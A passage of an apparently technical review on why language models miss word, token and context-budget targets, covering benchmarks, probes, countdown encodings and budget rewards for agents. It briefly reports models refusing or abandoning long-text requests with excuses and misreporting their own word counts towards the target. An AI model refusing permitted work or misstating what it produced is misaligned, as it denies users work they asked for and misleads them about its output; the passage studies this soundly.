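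Igbinedion and colleagues say that all the problems fitted comfortably within the models' limits, which they put at 60,000 to 128,000 tokens. For the largest puzzles, this depends on how many tokens a model uses per move. At 10 tokens per move, 4,095 moves take about 41,000 tokens, and at 20 they take about 82,000, before counting any other reasoning. Some of the refusals may therefore have been reasonable.

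The researchers attribute the behaviour to poor estimates of length. After each answer, they asked the model how many tokens the solution had required. Models that had shown signs of context anxiety guessed about 24% too high, and the others about 19% too low. But a model that gave up after 2,000 tokens might think the question referred to the full solution it never wrote and answer 40,000, which would count as an overestimate. The question also came after the model had stopped, so the estimates can't show that a wrong forecast caused it to stop. Asking before the first move and scoring only completed solutions would test the explanation more directly.

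In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) studied agents that searched government financial documents for answers or worked on machine learning competitions. A live indicator showed the agents what share of their context budget was in use, and they could replace earlier parts of a session with a summary (compaction). In one version of the experiment, the researchers instructed the agents not to consider compaction until 85% of the budget was in use.

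Kimi K3 first compacted at about 84% of a 128,000-token budget with this instruction, and at 29% without it. Removing the instruction moved DeepSeek V4 Pro's first compaction from 83% to 40% of a 256,000-token budget, while GPT-6.1 Sol changed less. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly ever compacted with the instruction, but without it typically started at 16% of the 128,000-token budget, with more than 100,000 tokens still free.

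The models had an accurate indicator, so a wrong count is unlikely to explain why they compacted early. Devoto and colleagues also use the term context anxiety here, but they note that training may have taught some models to keep their context short. Kimi K3's training, for instance, penalized overly long runs. Compacting early can be sensible if it removes material the model no longer needs. In these tests, it seems to have lowered the scores of Kimi and DeepSeek, which were about 8 points below those of a system with automatic compaction at budgets of 128,000 tokens or more. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss. With only 90 questions and 22 competitions, small differences could be due to chance.

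The models also differed in how they reacted to a warning that the context was almost full. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Opus usually gave its final answer instead of compacting its context to make room to continue. The other three mostly compacted, often after reading the compaction tool's instructions or looking through their history. A model's response to a budget therefore doesn't depend only on whether it reads the budget correctly.

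### Is there an internal signal for the space left?

No published study seems to have trained a probe to read how much of a context window or token budget remains. Merzouk and colleagues trained probes to predict how much of an answer remains, using only answers that ended on their own. That amount can differ greatly from the space left, since a model can be 20 tokens from the end of its answer with 100,000 tokens of its window free, or be in the middle of an explanation when only 20 tokens of space remain.

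A probe for remaining space would be easy to train and hard to interpret. If every text comes with a window of 200,000 tokens, the space left is always 200,000 minus the current position. A probe that reads only position would then predict it perfectly. The stated limit has to vary independently of the length of the text:

| Text so far | Stated limit | Space left |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
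| 40,000 | 200,000 | 160,000 |
| 140,000 | 200,000 | 60,000 |

A probe that reads position would give the same result for both texts of 40,000 tokens, and one that reads the stated limit would give the same result for both limits of 200,000. Only a probe that reads the space left would give the same result for the two cases with 60,000 tokens free. The messages should give the limit but no running total, or the probe could read the number of tokens left from the text.

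Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the space left in a line of text by comparing a character count with the line width, so a language model can do this kind of calculation. If researchers found a similar signal for the whole context, they could alter it during a long task while leaving the text and the stated limit unchanged. If the agent then began to summarise its work or finish early, it would be responding to its own estimate of the space left.

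## Why do models miss word and token targets?

A model can miss a length target by misreading the target, losing count of what it has written, comparing the count with the target incorrectly, or stopping at the wrong point. The size and direction of the misses are the first clues to which step failed.

### How far models missed in 2025

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, tested 26 models on 10,800 requests that specified a length. They used 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 open questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarise. They gave each task ten target lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and asked separately for exactly, at most and at least each length.

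For exact targets, the score depends on the relative deviation d:

d = (actual length − target) / target

score = 100 × e^(5d) if the answer is too short, or 100 × e^(−2d) if it is too long

With a target of 1,000 words, a 900-word answer scores 61 and a 1,100-word answer scores 82. Answers that are too short lose more points because a reader can cut extra text but can't restore what is missing. The table shows some of the results, averaged over all ten targets.

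| Model | Average deviation, exact target | Score, exact | Score, at most | Score, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13% | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 33% | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36% | 47.7 | 93.8 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

Only the first three models reached 60 on exact targets, roughly the score of a model that always writes 10% too little. Upper limits were much easier, since any short answer meets them.

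Scores also depended on the target length. For targets of up to 128 words, o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, stayed above 80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70, while eight models scored below 60. Between 256 and 2,048 words, o3-mini stayed above 70, but Gemini fell from 81 to 37. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored more than 40, the score for an answer that is 18% too short.

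The researchers also asked each model to state its word count at the end of its answer. In the examples they show, models given short targets wrote too many words and reported fewer than they had written, while models given long targets wrote too few and reported more. Both errors shift the reported number towards the target. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested length even when its answer was a different length, so it was probably repeating the number in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can't accurately recognise how much they have written. But the models could see the target when they reported their word counts, so those reports are poor evidence of what they had counted.

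All 26 models date from May 2025 or earlier, so these scores are no guide to the accuracy of current models.

### Newer models

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) asked 13 models to answer simple requests for facts or explanations in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the right number of words in 82.3% of its answers. GPT-5.5, with its reasoning switched off, did so in 62.7%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 55.0% and Kimi K2.6 in 34.3%.

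Most of the misses were small. The main comparison leaves out two Gemini models, whose saved answers were very short whatever the target. The other eleven models hit the target exactly in 49.5% of their answers. Their average error was 0.71 words across all answers, or about 1.4 words across the wrong ones. When six of the models could write anywhere from 8 to 12 words, 89.4% of their answers fell within that range.

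The most recent figures for longer texts come from *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning in which models write briefs with a cap of 3,000 words. The table gives average lengths in words, before any truncation.

| Model | Average length | Range | Briefs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 2,146 to 2,504 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,392 | 2,111 to 2,826 | 0 of 30 |
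| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,034 | 2,503 to 3,517 | 17 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 1,482 to 2,668 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 101 to 3,798 | 39 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 2,846 to 7,069 | 27 of 30 |

Without a cap, GPT-6 Astra wrote 7,084 words on average. Truncating a finished text can't make a model write less, so the prompts for the capped briefs must have differed, presumably by stating the limit. If the Claude models received the same prompts, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 exceeded a stated limit in most of their briefs. Fable's average is below 3,000 only because a content filter cut short nine of its 50 briefs.

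Staying under a cap is easier than hitting an exact target. Astra's briefs averaged 22% below the limit, which could be a deliberate margin or just the length that its usual format for a short brief produces. No published test seems to have given the newest models exact targets of several thousand words, so it is unclear whether they still miss such targets as badly as the models of 2025 did.

### Five possible causes

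Each of the following causes would leave a different pattern in the misses, and several could operate at once.

| Cause | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| The internal count is too coarse | Errors in both directions, larger relative to the target as the text grows |
| The model tracks tokens but the target is in words | Errors that depend on how long the words are |
| Training included few long answers or exact targets | Good results at common lengths and poor ones at rare lengths |
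| The model stops when its content is complete | Answers that vary less than the targets do, and depend on the topic |
| The model doesn't compare its count with the target | Misses even when both numbers are readable from the hidden states |

### Is the count too coarse?

Exact counting has some theoretical limits. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) examines the related problem of counting how often the last token of a text occurs in it. One attention head can pick out the matching tokens, and an MLP must then recover their number from the attention weights, much as in the 1/t example. To do this precisely for every count up to n, the MLP needs a width proportional to n. A transformer of fixed size therefore can't use this method to count accurately in texts of unlimited length.

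*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proved that some different inputs lead to final hidden states that are arbitrarily close together. A model can't respond differently to such inputs, which causes mistakes in counting and copying. For example, if the states after 990 and 1,000 words were indistinguishable, the model would be equally likely to stop at either point.

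These proofs don't imply that a model has to miss a 1,000-word target by a third. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, 2025) proves that transformers can express a very wide class of counting properties, including those involving polynomials of any degree. Training may not find the weights for this, but length control doesn't need an exact count. A model that always wrote 5% too little would score 78 on LIFEBench, higher than any of the 26 models.

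A count that becomes less precise relative to its size, such as one read from an attention weight of 1/t, would cause larger misses and explain why long targets are harder. It doesn't easily explain why models that missed long targets in LIFEBench so often wrote too little, since random error should make some answers too long. Noise could still bias answers somewhat towards ending early if the model stops as soon as its estimate reaches the target, because a single overestimate could then end the answer.

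*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models count when they can't see the target. Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models wrote 1,000 summaries of 100 to 400 tokens, and the researchers then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked for its length. The counting errors grew with the length of the text, and so did the errors in meeting the original targets. But the researchers measured both in tokens, and a model that is always 20% off misses by 20 tokens at a length of 100 and by 80 at 400. These results therefore don't show that counting becomes less precise in proportion to length.

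An attempt to divide the blame among several abilities also points to counting. Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, in four ways:

- To see whether a model could identify words, they had it write a running total after every word of a text.
- To test its counting, they had it write the total less often.
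- To test its planning, they asked it to assign a number of words to each part of an answer and compared the sum with the target.
- To test how well it adjusted its text, they compared the length it believed it had written with the target.

Counting contributed most to the total error, followed by identifying words. Planning contributed least, because the planned lengths added up almost exactly to the target.

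Yuan and colleagues calculate these contributions by dividing the error in the finished answers in proportion to the errors in the four tests, so the contributions don't show what caused the error. If the counting test gave an error of 20%, the other three gave 10% in total, and the finished answers missed by 15%, this method would assign 10 of the 15 percentage points to counting, whether or not counting caused them. The tests also required models to write their counts down, so they could miss a count that a model can use but can't state.

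Some reasoning models get around this difficulty by writing out the count. LIFEBench reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its thinking, wrote a draft, numbered the words and revised the draft if the total was wrong. This approach is consistent with *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024), which argues that a transformer can update a count only a fixed number of times in one pass through its layers, but can continue without that limit if it writes out the steps. For Claude, the method only partly solved the problem at short lengths and failed at long ones.

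### Words and tokens

Even a model that counted tokens perfectly would miss word targets. Suppose it assumes 1.35 tokens per word, so it writes exactly 1,350 tokens whenever a prompt asks for 1,000 words.

| Tokens per word in the finished text | Words written | Miss | LIFEBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1,080 | 8% too long | 85 |
| 1.35 | 1,000 | none | 100 |
| 1.45 | 931 | 7% too short | 71 |

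Simple prose might use fewer tokens per word than text full of technical terms. Converting between words and tokens can therefore produce noticeable misses, but not the average deviations of around 30% in LIFEBench. A text of 1,350 tokens would need 1.93 tokens per word to contain only 700 words.

Some evidence suggests that models convert between units with a fixed ratio. Dunefsky and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B's vectors for targets such as "10-word" with its vectors for the lengths of random character strings and DNA sequences. Each length in one unit matched a particular length in another, and the matching lengths lay close to a straight line, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97. A straight line means that one conversion factor works across the whole range. If the model used such a factor while writing, unusually long or short words would cause the errors in the table above.

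Token targets should then be easier than word targets, because they need no conversion. Xiao and colleagues tested both, using targets from 100 to 400 words and from 100 to 400 tokens. The table gives the average errors when the model received only the instruction.

| Model | Summaries, token targets | Summaries, word targets | Biographies, token targets | Biographies, word targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
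| Llama-3.1-8B | 108.7 tokens | 32.8 words | 97.6 tokens | 51.7 words |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 tokens | 60.6 words | 78.9 tokens | 55.1 words |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.2 tokens | 70.7 words | 80.5 tokens | 27.7 words |

The numerical error was smaller for words than for tokens in four of the six comparisons, even though 250 words make a longer text than 250 tokens. Llama also estimated a text's word count more accurately than its token count. Yuan and colleagues also found that models identify words more accurately than tokens, and suggest that models judge length mainly by meaning rather than by the number of steps they have taken.

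Models may also take "tokens" to mean "words". At 1.3 tokens per word, a model that wrote 250 words when asked for 250 tokens would overshoot by 75 tokens, which would account for much of Llama's error. People rarely ask for a number of tokens, so training does little to teach models the difference.

*Length Value Model* (2026) describes a version of LIFEBench that sets targets in tokens but keeps the same tasks and the same ten numbers. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, because 1,024 tokens make a shorter text than 1,024 words. A fair test of the two units would use targets that call for the same length of text, such as 1,000 words and 1,350 tokens.

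### Few long answers in training

A model that has rarely seen an answer of 8,000 words during training may give the end-of-sequence token a high probability long before that point. LIFEBench looked for a limit on answer length by asking models for at least 32,768 words, or for about their maximum output if they couldn't write that much. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the requested length even in the longest tenth of their answers. Most of the others stopped far below the maximum number of tokens they could produce, so that maximum doesn't explain their short answers.

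Some models refused requests for long texts or stopped early with an excuse. These responses became much more common for requests above 4,096 words and made up more than 10% of all responses at 8,192 words. A base model also refused, which suggests that the behaviour comes partly from pretraining data and not only from safety training.

Training on long texts helps models write more, but it doesn't make them better at hitting a target length. LongWriter versions of Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, trained to produce very long answers, scored 22 and 32 points higher than the standard versions at 8,192 words. But the average deviation across all ten targets rose from 70% to 102% for Llama and from 40% to 52% for GLM.

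Rare lengths also can't explain errors in short texts. Sentences of 24 words are common, yet Llama-3.1-70B missed that target by up to 4 words in half of its attempts. Examples of an exact target followed by an answer that meets it may be rare, but supplying them isn't always enough. In *LARFT*, a later study that shares several authors with LIFEBench, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on 8,732 answers with matching targets, and all four then scored lower on LIFEBench.

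### Stopping when the content is complete

A question about the boiling point of water needs only one sentence, so a model asked for 500 words on it may stop after 200 because it has covered the subject. A model asked for five words may write seven because the natural sentence has seven. This would produce the pattern in LIFEBench, where models exceeded short targets and fell short of long ones.

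Training could also produce this pattern, if models lean towards the lengths they have seen most often. Varying the topic could help distinguish the two explanations. If the content determines where an answer ends, answers on two topics with the same target should differ in length, and tasks with no natural ending should be easier to control. In LIFEBench, creative writing did score highest of the four kinds of task for 14 of the 26 models, while summaries scored lowest for 19.

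But the summaries also had the longest prompts, with documents of 10,000 to 15,000 words. To test the effect of prompt length, the researchers cut texts to less than 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000 words, or more than 5,000 words, and asked models to continue them. As the texts grew longer, 21 of the 26 models did worse, by up to 13.6 points. A continuation can be any length, so completed content doesn't explain this result. A coarse count fits it better, because a model that relies on absolute position counts less accurately when its answer begins after a long prompt.

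Very short answers give the strongest evidence that content affects whether models hit their targets. Llama-3.1-70B wrote sentences of up to 10 words almost without error when it could choose any content that ended in a given word. The much newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 missed 18% and 37% of their targets of 5 to 12 words in the test by Zhan and colleagues, where the answer had to state a particular fact. In that study, GPT-4o mini had to answer in five words but wrote the six-word sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The two studies differ in other ways, including the wording of the request, so asking one model for both kinds of sentence would be a better test.

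Models can also fit their content to the target before they start writing. GPT-6 Astra's capped briefs in *MA-Bench* were a third as long as its uncapped ones, and all 50 were within about 8% of their average length. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, writing a plan first reduced the error by 5.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, but increased it by 2.1 for GPT-4o mini. A model with a good plan can still miss the target if its sections come out shorter than intended.

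### A count without a comparison

A model may know the target and how much it has written without using the difference between them. *LARFT* offers some support for this. When Zhang and colleagues trained models only to count the words in a text, the models' scores for meeting length targets changed little. On LIFEBench, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 40.9 to 40.7. When the researchers then rewarded models for meeting targets, those that had first learned to count improved more than those that had not. This is consistent with counting helping only once a model has learned to act on the count. However, the models learned to count the words in finished texts, which may not have changed the count they keep while writing.

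Zhan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They phrased an exact length target in several ways and measured how often eleven models met it.

| Instruction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

Counting to ten is equally hard under every wording of the instruction, so the differences must come from how the model reads or uses the target. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% correct with the first wording to 4.7% with the last, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 82.3% to 79.0%. The problem is not limited to negative wording. In a comparison of nine models, a positive instruction that put the number at the end of the sentence produced 36.7% correct responses, compared with 54.9% for the standard instruction.

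Some of the wrong answers look as if the target had no effect. When asked to name the largest planet and avoid any word count other than five, DeepSeek Chat answered with one word, "Jupiter". Human readers had little trouble with these instructions. All five annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, yet models met the target 12.2 percentage points less often with this wording than with the standard one.

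Three attention heads that count down in Llama-3.1-70B appear to compare a sentence's length with its target, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku compares a line's length with the line width, so models probably make some comparison in short texts. The comparison may work over a sentence but fail over several pages, or it may have too little influence on the end-of-sequence token.

### What existing probes leave out

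Probes for remaining length can't settle this, because researchers trained most of them on answers to prompts without a length target. Merzouk and colleagues, for instance, labelled every token with the number of tokens that actually followed. When there is no target, that is the only remaining length to predict. With a target, there are two:

| After word 600 of an answer that will end at word 700 | Value |
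|---|---|
| Words the model will actually write | 100 |
| Words it needs to reach a target of 1,000 | 400 |

A probe that correctly reads 100 shows that an ending is near. It doesn't show whether the model also represents the missing 300 words.

The probes in *LARFT* are an exception, since Zhang and colleagues used prompts with targets from 128 to 512 words. They trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B's first output token to predict the length of the answer, and the predictions were accurate from about layer 10 onwards. They interpret this as planning. But the answer's length rises with the target in any model that follows instructions even roughly, so a probe that only picked up the target from the prompt would also do well. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the probes detected the model's own forecast or just the target.

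### How to find the failing step

A better experiment would change only the target. A researcher could ask for an essay on rivers in 300, 600 or 1,000 words and run the model on the same 200-word opening each time, leaving 100, 400 or 800 words to write. If a probe trained to predict the number of words remaining gives the same result in all three cases, the model is probably not comparing its count with the target, or it represents the difference in a form the probe can't read.

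The model would then finish each essay on its own, while separate probes followed the elapsed length, the target and the words still needed. Their training data should include many answers that missed their targets, or the probes couldn't learn to tell a target from an actual length. At each step, the researcher would also record how close the model is to stopping. Dräger uses a simple measure for this, which would also work for a language model:

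margin = score of the end-of-sequence token − highest score of any other token

With greedy decoding, the answer ends when the margin becomes positive. Suppose the essay with a target of 1,000 words ends at word 700. The readings just before the end would help to show what went wrong:

| Cause of the miss | Elapsed length | Target | Words still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse count | about 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0 |
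| Wrong conversion from tokens to words | correct in tokens, about 1,000 in words | 1,000 | about 0 |
| Unfamiliar length | 700 | about 700 | about 0 |
| Content complete | 700 | 1,000 | 300 |
| No comparison | 700 | 1,000 | no consistent value |

If the content is complete, the margin should rise after a concluding sentence even though the model still represents the text as too short. Inserting a new subtopic there should lower the margin again. An unfamiliar length could affect the stopping decision in other ways, but a stored target that stops growing as the requested number rises would be a clear sign that the length is unfamiliar.

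The readings alone wouldn't show that the model uses any of these numbers. To test that, the researcher could replace the hidden states that store the target with those from a request for 600 words, as Dunefsky and colleagues did for single sentences, and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If answers then ended near 420 words instead of 700, the stored target would be affecting where the model stops, and the constant 30% shortfall would have to arise in the count or the conversion. If they still ended near 700, the stored target would have little effect on where the model stops.

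## Do visible counters and length training fix the misses?

Researchers can also test why a model misses its target length by supplying what it might lack and checking whether the misses shrink. If they nearly disappear when software provides a running count, the model's own count was probably the main problem. If they disappear after training that rewards the right length, with no count provided, the model could probably already track its length but had not learned to use it to decide when to stop.

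Remedies differ in how much of the work they take over, which limits what their success can show:

| What the model receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| Only the target | Count, compare the count with the target, and stop |
| The target and a running total | Compare the two, and stop |
| The amount left | Stop when it reaches zero |

Most published counters count down, so they supply the comparison as well as the count.

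### A countdown in the input

Takase and Okazaki (2019), in *Positional Encoding to Control Output Sequence Length*, trained small transformers to write news headlines one character at a time. The original transformer adds a vector of sines and cosines of each token's position to its embedding. They replaced the position, pos, with the distance to the target length, len − pos:

component 2i = sin((len − pos) / 10000^(2i/d))

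component 2i + 1 = cos((len − pos) / 10000^(2i/d))

Here d is the number of components in the vector. With d = 4, the vectors for two neighbouring positions are

30 characters left: (−0.99, 0.15, 0.296, 0.955)

29 characters left: (−0.66, −0.75, 0.286, 0.958)

The first two components change sharply with every character and the other two change slowly, so together they can identify the number of remaining characters over a wide range. Position 20 of a 50-character headline gets the same vector as position 45 of a 75-character one, because both have 30 characters left. During training, len is the length of the correct headline, so the model can learn to end headlines when no characters remain. After training, the user chooses len.

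The table gives the typical miss, in characters, for English headlines. It is the square root of the average squared miss.

| Model | Information about length | Target 30 | Target 50 | Target 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 13.9 | 11.8 | 24.9 |
| LenInit, a recurrent network | The target, once at the start | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Transformer with countdown | The number left, at every step | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

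The countdown was the most accurate, but LenInit still missed by only about a third of a character, even though it received the target only once and had to track its own progress. Training alone can therefore teach a network to count and to use the count to decide when to stop, at least for short texts and in a recurrent design.

The countdown was just as accurate when Takase and Okazaki removed every headline of exactly the target length from the training data. This is a fairly easy test, because the countdown for a longer headline includes all the same values.

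### The same model with and without a countdown

Butcher, O'Keefe and Titchener (2024), in *Precise Length Control in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to two chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They left the models' rotary position encoding unchanged, added the countdown to the token embeddings, scaled it to a similar size, and fine-tuned the models on 110,000 questions and answers. For a 100-token answer to a 5-token question, the countdown can run from 105 to 1 over the whole text or from 100 to 1 over the answer alone. The two versions did about equally well.

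For comparison, they also fine-tuned Mistral on prompts that stated the target length, such as "Answer the following question in 112 tokens:". All three models then summarised news articles, and each summary had a target length.

| Model | Form of the target | Average miss, in tokens | Similarity to reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | In the prompt | 24.8 | 0.698 |
| Mistral 7B | Countdown | 2.8 | 0.698 |
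| Llama 3 8B | Countdown | 2.4 | 0.699 |

The two versions of Mistral make an unusually clean comparison because both were trained with length targets. The countdown cut the average miss by 89% without lowering the similarity score. The version with a target in the prompt could evidently write the right kind of summary, so it lacked a precise count, a precise comparison with the target, or both. The countdown supplies both, so we can't tell from this experiment which was missing.

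The countdown was in tokens, while users usually ask for words. The unit is easy to change because the software does the counting. *Controlling the Output Length of Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes a countdown in characters for a model that writes pieces of words. If the target is 40 characters and the model has written pieces of 4 and 6 characters, the next vector encodes 30. A model given this number doesn't need to convert between units.

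### Accurate counts at unfamiliar lengths

A correct count doesn't help if the model hasn't learned to use it. *Progress Ratio Embeddings* (Botcazou, Amghar and colleagues, 2025) tested the countdown in BART, a 400-million-parameter model with separate networks for reading an article and writing its summary. When the target was the length of the reference summary, BART missed it by only 1.6 tokens on average. The researchers then asked for summaries of random lengths, many much longer than those in the training data.

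They compared the countdown with a signal that encodes only relative progress, r = t/l, where t is the current step and l is the target length. The table shows the share of summaries that missed the target length by more than 20 tokens.

| Target, in tokens | Countdown | Relative progress |
|---|---|---|
| 300 to 349 | 10.8% | 0.4% |
| 500 to 549 | 37.0% | 4.3% |
| 700 to 749 | 64.8% | 10.9% |
| 950 to 999 | 95.8% | 19.8% |

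The countdown was exact in every row, so a poor count can't explain these failures. Long summaries were rare in training, so the model had seldom seen the vector for "700 left". Relative progress runs from 0 to 1 in summaries of any length, so the model has seen the whole range many times. These results are direct evidence that unfamiliar lengths can cause misses on their own, as well as through any effect on counting.

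In a long text, each token changes relative progress, r, very little: by only 0.001 when the target is 1,000 tokens. Botcazou and colleagues encode r as sines and cosines of 512 × r × x, where x runs from 0 to nearly 1 across the vector. Each token then shifts the fastest components by about half a radian, which is enough to tell neighbouring steps apart.

The method worked less well in another model, T5, which missed by an average of 7.9 tokens on the same collection of news summaries, compared with 0.5 for BART. Without any length information, both models missed the reference lengths by about 20 tokens.

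### Text that ends on time but reads badly

Automatic quality scores changed little in most of these experiments. With BART, word overlap with the reference summaries rose from 44.2 to 44.5 with the countdown and to 45.3 with relative progress. But the models with length control received the length of the reference summary, which can raise overlap without improving the writing. The effect also varied with the target length. In the headline experiment, the countdown raised word overlap from 47.3 to 54.0 at 75 characters, but lowered the overlap of two-word phrases from 29.8 to 27.0 at 30 characters.

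Controlling length can make a sentence worse when the target is wrong. *Improving Citation Text Generation* (2024) applies length control to sentences that describe a cited paper. One sentence with too short a target stopped mid-clause at "but their scalability". Another, with too long a target, contained the redundant phrase "distillation-based distillation approach".

Butcher and colleagues asked Llama a question that the supplied passage didn't answer. With a target of 10 tokens, it wrote "There is no answer." With a target of 200, the countdown helped it finish at 197 tokens, but it had no more content to add, so it padded the answer by making the same point three times and then offering further help.

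One way around this is to treat the number as an upper limit. In another version of the training, the researchers started the countdown a random amount above the answer's true length, so the model learned that it could finish early. Mistral's answers stayed close to short limits but often ended before reaching long ones.

Fine-tuning with a countdown can also make a model depend on it. On multiple-choice tests, the models did poorly until the researchers added the countdown to the candidate answers. Even then, Mistral scored lower than before on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation.

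### Counts written into the text

Adding vectors to the embeddings requires access to the model's weights. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes a method called CAPEL that needs only a prompt. The prompt tells the model to put the number of words still to be written in front of each word, and to stop after writing zero. With a target of four, the output might be "4 Rivers 3 carry 2 silt 1 downstream 0". Deleting the numbers leaves a four-word sentence.

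A visible countdown raised GPT-4.1's strict compliance with length targets from below 30% to above 95% on MT-Bench-LI, a collection of chat requests with length constraints. The model had no special training for this format, so it must already have been able to fit its text to a countdown. A lack of suitable content therefore probably didn't cause most of its original misses.

The paper presents the countdown numbers as a way round the lack of a reliable internal word counter. The result fits that explanation, but the prompt also removes the need to compare a running count with the target. The model only has to read the last number, subtract one and follow an explicit rule for when to stop. A better test of the count would have the model number its words upwards, so that it still had to make the comparison. If the misses returned, the comparison would be the weak part.

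Writing a number before every word also uses many more tokens. If each marker takes three tokens and each word takes 1.3, a 500-word answer grows from 650 tokens to 2,150, so the user waits longer and pays more.

Less frequent markers would use fewer tokens, but the model would have to keep track of its length between them. In *Hansel* (2024), Song, Lee and Ko use special tokens, hidden from the reader, that record the remaining length at intervals. They also include techniques to prevent abrupt endings, and report that the text stays coherent and fluent. They test the method on models of about 3 billion parameters with four different position encodings, to check that it doesn't depend on one way of encoding position.

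Xiao and colleagues, who found that models often misjudge the length of a text they are given, propose giving the model feedback on its length while it writes so that it can adjust the rest of the text. If the model has covered most of its subject by word 300, this feedback lets it add detail, whereas a sudden signal to stop can only cut the text short.

### Training on the target alone

The other approach leaves the counting to the model and changes what training rewards. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), an early example, trained models on requests with length limits. MT-Bench-LI comes from this line of work, and Zhang and colleagues note that models often broke its limits. Training on examples of the right length doesn't always help, and four small models in the *LARFT* study became worse at meeting length targets after fine-tuning on such examples.

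Reinforcement learning gives more direct feedback. The model writes several answers to the same request, a formula scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck used this approach to train reasoning models to meet a token target stated in the prompt. A simple reward for this purpose combines correctness with a penalty for missing the target:

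reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α × |target − actual length|

Suppose α, the penalty per token of length error, is 0.0005 and the target is 1,000 tokens. A correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores 1, a correct answer of 1,400 scores 0.8, and a wrong answer of 1,000 scores 0. A correct answer therefore scores higher than a wrong one of the target length if it misses the target by less than 2,000 tokens. A larger α would give more precise lengths but might lead to fewer correct answers.

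If a model learns to meet its targets this way, it must get information about its length from its own text or hidden states, since the prompt contains only the target. But this doesn't show that it could count before training. Training may have improved both the count and the model's use of it, and the *LARFT* results suggest that both matter. The model could also have learned how many steps or checks usually fill 1,000 tokens. Reasoning is especially suited to this, because a model can repeat or skip a check more easily than it can lengthen a short answer.

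### Agents with a visible budget

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) combined a visible counter with length rewards in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a grid world described in text. The budgets limited turns, calls to the apps' APIs or tokens, and they trained a separate agent for each kind of budget.

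The prompt stated the total budget, and after every turn a message gave the amount left. For token budgets, the agent was also asked to decide before each turn how many tokens to use. The agent therefore had an accurate total between turns, but it still had to judge the length of each turn as it wrote.

The researchers compared ten budget-dependent training methods, most of which score an agent by its success and the number of tokens it uses relative to the budget. The table shows how five rewards would score four runs with a budget of 2,000 tokens.

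| Reward | Success, 1,800 tokens | Success, 3,000 tokens | Failure, 1,800 tokens | Failure, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | −0.46 |
| Dual, at its maximum penalty | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

Gate rewards only successes within the budget, while Gate-Neg also penalizes every overspend equally. Sigmoid-Gate subtracts more as the overspend grows. Dual combines a penalty for the size of the overspend with a flat penalty that increases if agents exceed the budget in more than 5% of runs. According to Lamb and colleagues, Gate-Neg's reward comes from the large model Kimi K3, and another large model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, uses a penalty that rises steadily with spending.

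All the agents saw the same budget messages, so the untrained ones show how well a counter works without training. Across the range of token budgets, the untrained 9B model stayed within the limit in fewer than half of its runs. Training on task success alone helped, but the resulting agents used about the same number of tokens whatever budget the prompt stated. The better budget rewards taught agents to act on the count they could already see, so they solved more tasks within the budget and kept to it more often.

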